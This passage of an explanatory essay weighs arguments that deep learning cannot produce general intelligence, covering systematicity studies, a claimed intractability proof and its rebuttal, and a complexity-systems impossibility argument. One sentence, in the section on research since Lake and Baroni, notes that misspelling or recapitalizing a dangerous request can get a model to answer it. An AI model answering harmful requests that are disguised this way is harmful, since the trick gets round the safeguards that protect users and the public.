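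The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by modern standards. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, on 100,000 episodes that each had their own randomly generated set of rules. In each episode it had to interpret new phrases after seeing a few examples, so the training taught it how to pick up a new language rather than any particular one. They then froze the parameters and gave it the test that the people had taken. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got 82.4% right, and 77.8% on the longer answers, when they sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. When they took only its most probable answers, it got everything right.

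Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training, at about the rate people made them, so the closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive than it looks. Their results on an existing benchmark called SCAN are more informative. In one SCAN test, a network sees the word "jump" only on its own, then has to follow commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer failed 99.27% of the time with ordinary training, but the same architecture failed 0.22% of the time with meta-learning. Here the systematicity came from how the network was trained, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had looked for its source in a system's architecture.

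The network still failed every time SCAN required longer outputs than it had practised, and every time another benchmark, COGS, used unfamiliar sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the phrases are new, and that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network generalise beyond that.

### What researchers have found since

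Goodale and Mascarenhas think even this was too generous. They tested Lake and Baroni's model again and found that it did poorly on rules only slightly outside its training. The training languages had included rules such as "repeat five times" but never "repeat nine times", because no output could be longer than eight circles. The model was also unsystematic on many problems of the kind it had been trained on.

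They also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, not a demonstration that a network can behave systematically. If a language had only four sentences, a speaker could memorise a list of all four and make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why nobody ever knows just three of them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise treats the 1988 challenge as one about how minds represent thoughts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), which is also critical of Lake and Baroni, adds that a single systematic network wouldn't contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, since they set no limits on what networks can implement. A training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict them.

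This may well save the 1988 argument as a claim about psychology, but it makes the argument much less useful to the critic. Most people define general intelligence by what a system can do. By that definition, a machine that could do everything people can would be generally intelligent, even if no psychologist could explain why it was so systematic.

The failures of a network with 1.4 million parameters are also weak evidence about LLMs, which can have a million times as many. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, are more positive about LLMs. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. LLMs can also combine ideas that have probably never appeared together, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They are still less systematic than people in some ways.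 For example, misspelling a dangerous request or changing its capitalization can get a model to answer it.

Researchers have also looked inside the networks and found that some parts of a transformer learn to copy an item from earlier in the text more or less regardless of what it is, much as a rule for "P and Q" applies whatever P is. Together with other parts, they let a model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". These mechanisms can be fragile, and this one breaks if the sentence structure changes slightly. Griffiths and colleagues expect that networks fall somewhere between implementing symbol systems and doing without symbols entirely. Training has evidently produced at least some mechanisms that work like symbols, contrary to the essayist's assumption that deep learning produces only mimicry.

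One of their findings does support the essayist's argument. Networks have acquired these abilities only by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. That could be a problem for skills that people have never written down.

### Marcus's milder conclusion

Marcus started from the same worry as the essayist and reached a more defensible conclusion. In the 1990s he trained small networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They learned this and usually got new even numbers right, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). The last digit of every training example was 0, so the network learned always to output 0 there, and backpropagation never adjusted the connections from that digit's input because it was never on. Adding units and layers didn't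 help.

The network's answer fits the training data just as well as the right one. People prefer "repeat the number" because they expect simple rules to apply everywhere, and Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to give a network a similar bias. But their network also failed when tested too far beyond its training, so the problem Marcus identified remains.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limitations and put the words "thus far" in nine of the headings. The qualifier was wise, because some of his examples have dated. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for common-sense questions such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, which any chatbot can now answer. He proposed keeping deep learning and combining it with symbolic systems that are better at inference and abstraction. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which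 is useful but not the only tool anyone needs.

If Marcus is right, deep learning alone won't lead to general intelligence, but a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic methods might, perhaps soon. Whether a network that uses symbolic tools still counts as deep learning is a separate question. Either way, his argument doesn't support a forecast of no AGI by 2043.

### How far the argument can lower a credence

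For the claim that deep learning alone can't succeed, the argument needs two premises: that general intelligence requires structured symbols, and that training won't produce them in a network. Suppose the critic is 90% sure of the first and, if it is true, 80% sure of the second. The argument then has a 72% chance of being sound. If it isn't sound, she falls back to a credence of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, so her credence that deep learning alone can succeed is

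0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06

A fall from 20% to 6% is substantial, but 80% confidence in the second premise is hard to defend now that researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms in trained networks. If she is only 30% sure of that premise, her credence falls only to about 15%. To lower it to 0.1%, she would have to be 99.5% sure that both premises are true. Neither premise is a truth of logic, so by Cromwell's rule she can't lower her credence to zero.

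The essay's forecast was about AGI by any method, so its argument also requires that nobody will build a generally intelligent hybrid by 2043. If she gives that a 50% chance and keeps the more generous figures for the other two premises, the argument has a 36% chance of being sound. It would lower the Future Fund's estimate from 20% to about 13%.

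## The claimed proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

The argument about symbols depends on premises about psychology that nobody can prove, so a mathematical theorem would be much more useful to the critic. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". This would rule out deep learning along with every other way of learning from data. But the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, and human behaviour is far from arbitrary.

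### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. For an input of *n* bits, a program that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps when *n* is 100. A program that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which would take 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A problem is tractable if some program can solve it in polynomial time, which means in at most about *n*^*c* steps for some fixed power *c*, and intractable otherwise.

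Proving outright that a problem is intractable is extremely difficult, so researchers usually prove something weaker. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is 3-SAT, whose input is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", each with three variables. The question is whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Checking one assignment is easy, but 100 variables have 2^100 possible assignments.

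A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP. 3-SAT is one example. Most computer scientists think no such fast method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it, so calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP. Machine learning programs also make random choices, so ruling out fast ones requires a slightly stronger assumption, NP ⊄ BPP, which means that even fast randomised programs can't solve some problems in NP.

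### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, described in up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

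Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. On the right, |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. Dr Ingenia is also allowed to fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success is at least δ(*n*). Both ε and δ only have to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

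This is a very low bar. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, then with *n* = 100 and *d* = 3, a program that is right 50.0001% of the time is good enough, and Dr Ingenia needs to find such a program in only one attempt in a million.

Dr Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors or bias, a good enough program is guaranteed to exist, and Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for engineers who train on text from the internet.

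### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction: it shows that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard. In that problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance, each sample is a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly.
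- In the chance case, no program of length at most *k*, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Deciding which of the two cases holds is NP-hard, even though the cases are so different. This follows from a theorem that Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

Now suppose somebody has a fast learning method that can do Dr Ingenia's task. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

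1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set *K* = *k*, and run the learning method on the samples.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so the learning method will almost certainly find one that beats chance in at least one run. In the chance case, no such program exists. Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would be a fast randomised solution to an NP-hard problem. If NP ⊄ BPP, no such solution exists, so the learning method can't exist either. The theorem is therefore conditional on NP ⊄ BPP, which nobody has proved.

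### What the theorem is supposed to imply

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human but isn't. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would be a fast method for the whole task. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest go further and say that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI.

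Some of this wouldn't follow even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour. A proof that no fast method can be relied on for every case doesn't rule out one that works in some cases. For example, nobody has published a fast way to factor every large number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can factor a power of ten with a million digits. Van Rooij and colleagues have a better argument against people who call AGI inevitable, because those people can't prove that any method will produce it.

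Van Rooij and colleagues also say that today's AI systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to reconcile with what LLMs can do. Predicting the next word of a human text has the same form as Dr Ingenia's task, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and ten of them would be acceptable, a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries. LLMs do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that rigorous ones expose the differences. This is often true, but the theorem requires only a tiny advantage over guessing, which a system can have even if people can tell it from a human.

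### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found that the proof uses *D* for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which may not resemble human behaviour. The first step of the reduction therefore runs the learning method on data it was not meant to handle. A method that worked only on human behaviour might produce a useless program in the perfect case, and the procedure would then give the wrong answer.

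The proof works if the learning method has to succeed on every distribution, and the appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper includes this requirement. But then Dr Ingenia has to learn any pattern that a short enough program could produce. Building AGI doesn't require a method that powerful, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are unlearnable. As Guerzhoy points out in a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the theorem establishes only that, under standard assumptions, systems like LLMs can't learn some patterns that a computer can generate quickly.

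A general problem can be hard even when an important special case of it is easy. In 2-SAT, every condition has two variables, and computers can solve it quickly even when there are millions of variables in total. The general version, which allows conditions of any length, is NP-hard. Concluding from this that 2-SAT is intractable would be the mistake that Guerzhoy describes.

He also points out that the same proof would show that image recognition is impossible. The proof's mathematical structure would be exactly the same if "AGI" were replaced by "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, so its labels are a sample of human behaviour. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network whose five best guesses included the right category about 85% of the time. Five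 random guesses would include it 0.5% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet has a small, fixed set of categories, whereas people cope with an open-ended range of situations. That difference is real, but the proof does not rely on it. Perfect-vs-Chance has only two possible behaviours, fewer than the number of categories in ImageNet.

Guerzhoy lists his reply as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim about AGI in a later article without citing his objection.

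### Could somebody repair the proof?

Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-level intelligence, and he sees three obstacles to any such proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn it.

One difficulty with the proof is that nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour. A reduction would have to turn every instance of some hard problem into samples of human behaviour, so the mathematician would need to know exactly what such samples look like. What we know suggests they are highly structured. For example, photographs of the world have regularities that random dots don't, and the moves of human chess players follow the rules of chess.

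Another way to repair the proof would be to find human behaviour that is provably unlearnable and also necessary for general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, and some computations produce results that are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy's example is the one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers for encoding a message. If the pad isn't in the training data, no machine can learn to predict the coded messages a person will write. But another person couldn't predict them either, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than we are. If the data included the pad and the person's working, the task might become easy.

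The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small detectors all over a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof would have to show that no method has a bias that suits human behaviour. But children learn to behave like people from a few years' experience, presumably because evolution gave them the right bias. If so, at least one such bias exists. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a good one for machines, which is a reason to doubt that they will learn human-level intelligence but doesn't prove that learning it is intractable.

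Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known arguments against LLMs by the kind of limit they involve, such as tasks that no computer can do or patterns that a network can't represent. He classed many of them, including LeCun's argument that LLMs lack a model of the world, as claims that LLMs can't learn something from a feasible amount of data. None of the arguments was close to a proof, usually because cognitive scientists can't yet define the task precisely or because worst-case results don't cover typical cases.

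The theorem should therefore hardly affect the critic's credence. If she starts at 0.2 and thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will extend the proof to human behaviour, she should lower her credence to 0.19.

### No free lunch

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of theorems about what AI can't do and found that some were too specific to be widely useful or relied on implicit assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems, which LeCun cited against the idea of a literally general intelligence, are the best-known example of a result that depends heavily on its assumptions. They show that every learning method does equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely.

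A small case shows why. There are eight strings of three bits, and 2^8 = 256 ways to label each of them 0 or 1. Suppose a learning program has seen the labels of six strings and has to guess the other two. Four of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two strings. Each unseen string is labelled 0 in two of these four and 1 in the other two, so any guess about its label is right in half of them, whatever method the program uses.

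This is indisputable, but it gives every labelling the same weight, and for longer strings almost all labellings are random noise. If the world were like that, people couldn't learn anything either. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better than others once problems have more structure.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result, not an average over problems, so a method fails if it can't handle even one kind of data. Research on learning often uses this standard. Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the usual definition of learnability is worst-case in two ways, because a method must learn every function in a class and must do so however the examples are distributed.

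Relaxing the second requirement can make learning much easier. Blanc, Koch and colleagues constructed a class of patterns that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the usual definition. If the examples have to come from a source that a computer can simulate efficiently, a program can learn the same class in polynomial time. This shows that a worst-case result can be very misleading about more ordinary data, but it doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, because the unlearnable patterns in their theorem also come from sources that a computer can simulate efficiently.

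A theorem about which sources of data are learnable would be more relevant. In other work, Hirahara and Nanashima give a condition under which a program can efficiently learn to predict a sequence. The condition depends on how well a program can compress the sequence by predicting each item from the earlier ones. Human text compresses well, which is encouraging for deep learning, but nobody has shown that human behaviour as a whole meets the condition.

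### A real limit on deep learning

Some theorems do limit deep learning in particular, including one discussed in an online essay, *The subset parity learning problem*. Suppose somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a 100-bit string, then labels strings by whether they have an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. The learner has to work out the rule from labelled strings. Backpropagation can't make gradual progress, because a guess with one position wrong predicts the labels no better than a guess with fifty wrong. The network gets almost no indication of how to improve its guess, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the string. The essay compares this to searching with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" when pressed, but answers at random except about once in 10^30 presses.

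This result applies to a specific method and task, and it shows why the method fails. It doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people can't spot the rule by looking at examples either. They can work it out with school algebra, given slightly more than 100 strings and a lot of time. An LLM can write a program that does the same algebra in a fraction of a second. So a limit on what training can put directly into a network's parameters need not limit what the trained network can do.

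The networks that Rumelhart and colleagues taught to recognise parity in 1985 had at most eight inputs, so there were at most 256 cases to learn. Intractability results describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, and may not matter for inputs of any particular length. The parity result is still a good reason not to train a network on that task, so another online essay, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. But van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't give a value of *n* at which learning becomes infeasible, so it can't show that the situations people deal with are above that value.

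The theorem also requires the program to fit within the length limit *K*, so its standard for success is stricter than the tiny margin over guessing suggests. The reduction depends on this limit. In the chance case, no program of length up to *k* beats coin-tossing, but a much longer one might. If the learning method could return a program that long, finding one that worked wouldn't reveal which case it was. Engineers don't have to find anything close to the shortest program that works, and they routinely train networks far larger than necessary. Cryptographers can prove that some patterns are unlearnable even without a length limit, but they need stronger assumptions than NP ⊄ BPP.

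### When an assumption fails

In October 2026 a well-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables grows exponentially, at least as fast as *c*^*n* for some *c* greater than 1. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic (October 2026) posted another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

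The refutation also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis. Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to believe the problem is hard. Some of those problems may still be hard, but researchers will need other arguments to show it.

P versus NP remains open, and the hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which says only that the time needed for problems like 3-SAT eventually outgrows every polynomial. A method can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, a method that takes 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps on a problem with *n* variables would need about 10^30 steps for 1,000 variables.

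Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is unaffected because it depends on NP ⊄ BPP, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But their claim that learning human-level cognition would take "astronomical" resources has become harder to defend. NP-hardness shows only that, if NP ⊄ BPP, the running time eventually outgrows every polynomial. A running time of *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps also outgrows every polynomial, but for *n* = 100 it is about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in under six hours. Before October, a defender of the theorem could have appealed to the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the true running time was much closer to exponential.

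Guerzhoy questions whether sceptics should assume that P ≠ NP. He argues that if the human mind is a product of physical processes, then the Earth has already produced human-level intelligence. If doing so is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP, which is only a somewhat unusual view among computer scientists, would be more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence. But a simpler explanation is consistent with P ≠ NP. Evolution only had to produce minds that could cope with one fairly orderly world, not solve the general problem in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem. Engineers who use deep learning don't have to solve that problem either.

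## The argument that no mathematical model can capture a mind

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, roughly because the world is too disorderly for any computer to cope with it as people do. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They kept the core argument in a longer second edition (2025) and defended it against objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). If they are right, a critic of deep learning needs no other argument, because their conclusion covers every program a computer could run, including every deep network.

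### The argument in the book

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that can cope with problems in the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. The only way to build AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
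3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

They add that engineers will never build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, either.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the book's seven marks of a complex system in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*:

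- It evolves, gaining and losing parts.
- Its parts differ in kind, and how they interact depends on what they are.
- Several basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that long-run averages are a poor guide to what it will do.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can make a huge difference later.

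The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Simon isn't sure that the brain has all seven features, because researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. They consider whether new mathematics might one day capture complex systems, but think it would have to be a bigger advance than calculus. They also point out that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come.

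The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is. Perpetual motion would break the law of conservation of energy, but no comparable law forbids a good model of a complex system. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that the book shows only that current mathematics is inadequate. He also notes that the book relies on a complex systems textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, who describe such systems as "algorithmic" and reject the claim that they will never be understood. Landgrebe and Smith answer that "algorithmic" there refers to processes in nature, not to programs a computer could run.

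### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The 2026 paper puts most of the emphasis on one of the seven features. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity *X* that varies over time, this means that

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows

The left-hand side is the average of *X* over a period of length *T* in a single case, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. Tracking one molecule for long enough would give the same information as taking a snapshot of them all. Heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic.

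Their other example, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% per round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds and loses the other half. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out per round as

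√0.9 ≈ 0.949

so the typical player loses about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

This is a good warning against relying on averages, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to learn. The odds never change, so a program trained on a few thousand rounds would learn that the factor is 1.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half. That simple model describes the process completely, even though the process is non-ergodic, and the program could use it to calculate both averages and find a better strategy. For example, a player who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically gains about 0.6% per round.

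Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is easy to model, but say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. We would need experiments, not a definition of ergodicity, to find out how much of human behaviour follows patterns that a network could learn.

### What learning theory guarantees

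The next step connects all this to machine learning. Suppose engineers test a trained program *f* on *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*. Its average error is

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. If the test examples and all future cases come from the same probability distribution, and *n* is large, this figure will almost certainly be close to the program's average error in future. If the distribution changes, the program may do much worse. Landgrebe and Smith argue that where human intelligence is concerned, the distribution always changes, because people and their surroundings are both complex systems. No sample of past behaviour can then be adequate, and no model trained on one will match human intelligence.

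Changes of this kind do cause failures. Marcus's small networks, which learned to copy even numbers and then got every odd number wrong, are a clear example. But losing a guarantee is not the same as failing. Suppose a program makes mistakes in 2% of familiar cases, and that one new case in ten is unlike anything in its training. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × *u*

where *u* is its error rate on the unfamiliar cases. The theory allows *u* to be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. To find out which, someone has to test the program. Landgrebe and Smith need *u* to be high for every network that anybody could ever train, and the missing guarantee gives them no reason to think so.

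Some guarantees in learning theory don't assume a fixed distribution. For example, suppose a program must make 10,000 yes-or-no predictions using the advice of 100 forecasters. A standard method gives more weight to the forecasters who have done well so far. Its expected error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above that of the best forecaster, even if an opponent chooses the events to be as hard to predict as possible. This shows that a changing world doesn't rule out learning, but it doesn't show that deep learning will succeed, because all the forecasters may be bad.

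The argument may also prove too much. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, so their reasoning should apply to any network that learns about the natural world. Yet networks recognise animals in photographs very well. Landgrebe and Smith allow for this by granting that partial models of complex systems can work, and they say that LLMs are a partial model of language that gets syntax mostly right. The dispute is then about how good a partial model can get. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a limit that no partial model can exceed and show that general intelligence lies beyond it.

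### The universal approximation theorem

Supporters of deep learning sometimes reply with a theorem of their own. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of it in 1989. Take any continuous function *F* that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, any closed and bounded region *K* of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. There is a network with a single hidden layer,

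*g*(*x*) = *C* σ(*Ax* + *b*)

whose output differs from *F*(*x*) by less than ε for every *x* in *K*. Here *A*, *b* and *C* are the network's parameters, and σ is the response curve of each hidden unit. The curve can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

It is easy to see why this works with one input. A hidden unit with a steep S-shaped curve is almost a step, and subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow bump. Placing enough of these bumps side by side, each at the right height, approximates any continuous curve as closely as needed.

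If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, some network can therefore imitate it. Landgrebe and Smith point out three restrictions:

- **Existence only:** The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
- **A fixed function on a bounded region:** Complex systems have open and shifting ranges of inputs.
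- **A stable target:** There has to be a definite function to approximate, and they doubt that there is one for the behaviour of a complex system.

They are right about training. Even if the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, it doesn't show that training will find it, so it doesn't prove that deep learning will produce general intelligence.

The other two restrictions are less of an obstacle than they seem. A person's answer to the same question may change from one day to the next, but it can still be a function of the question and everything that came before it. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, imagined Mary saying something in the seventh round of a conversation that makes sense only in light of the third. A model that uses only the previous remark can't account for this, but an LLM processes the whole conversation, up to a maximum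 length, each time it answers. People are also partly unpredictable, but a network can handle this by learning a probability for each possible reply.

The theorem helps the supporters only by showing that a network's inability to represent the right function is not the obstacle, and Landgrebe and Smith agree. Whether training can find that function remains open.

### Simulating a brain from physics

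A more ambitious reply starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. His computer was a quantum one, because an ordinary computer can't meet the strict standard he set. The brain is a physical system, and by the laws of quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to

*U*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ)

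where *H*, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical description of the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. If Deutsch is right, a computer that had *H* and the brain's starting state could work out everything the brain would do.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that modern physics doesn't support. They also say that nobody could obtain the simulation's inputs, which would include *H*, the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, and everything in the environment that affects them. Finally, they say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict how an open environment will develop.

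The second reply is correct as a comment on engineering, because nobody is going to build AGI by measuring 10²⁶ particles. Even small brains are hard to simulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the book, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons whose behaviour scientists still couldn't model, although they had mapped all its connections.

But Landgrebe and Smith concede a lot in this reply. In the book, they define mathematical impossibility as the absence of a solution for reasons of pure mathematics, "not because of any shortcomings in the data". Being unable to measure the starting state is such a shortcoming. They now say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if its equations and starting state were known, and they insist that the mind is entirely physical. So they are claiming that people can't obtain the right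 model, which mathematics alone doesn't settle.

The reply that a simulation would follow only one course of events also fails. Every person lives through only one course of events too, and can't predict how the world will develop. A simulation that responded to its surroundings as intelligently as a person does would be as intelligent as that person.

### Does AGI need a model of a brain?

Deep learning doesn't depend on simulating a brain, and engineers don't start with a theory of how the mind works when they train a network. The reader who reviewed the book for Astral Codex Ten wrote that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time", and thought the book drew very strong conclusions from "strong but leaky propositions".

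The argument's weakest premise is that AGI can only be built by emulating the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system (doing what it does in the same way) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method), and he thinks most AI researchers want only the second. People also vary widely in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range, not match any one person. It wouldn't have to be perfect either. When Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, Rapaport answers that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

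Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say nobody knows how to model even a parrot's response to a new situation at any level of accuracy. That may be true of parrots, but it is a claim about what scientists understand, and engineers have often trained networks to do things that nobody understood well enough to program.

Simon makes a related distinction between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build computer models of storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a model that predicts everything one person will say next year, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, which needn't be as complex as a human.

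Simon thinks a computer could be complex in the book's sense. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules, intricate patterns form and interact. Training a deep network is non-ergodic, because different runs can get stuck in different places, and it can be close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith reject such examples because a program's output may resemble that of a complex system without the program being one. But by their own definition, an AI counts as AGI if it copes with the world's problems about as well as people do, so a program whose output is good enough to do that would qualify whether or not it is complex.

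Suppose the critic is 80% sure that nobody can build a predictive model of a brain, but only 10% sure that AGI needs one. The argument then has an 8% chance of being sound. If it isn't, she keeps her earlier credence of 0.2, so the argument lowers it only to about 0.18. Becoming more certain about brains would hardly strengthen the argument, because nearly all the doubt is about whether AGI needs such a model.

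### How people cope with novelty

Brains, like neural networks, have no guarantee that the future will resemble the experience they learned from. A child learns from a few years of experience in a few places, then has to live in a world that keeps changing. People still have general intelligence, so the lack of that guarantee doesn't by itself rule it out for networks.

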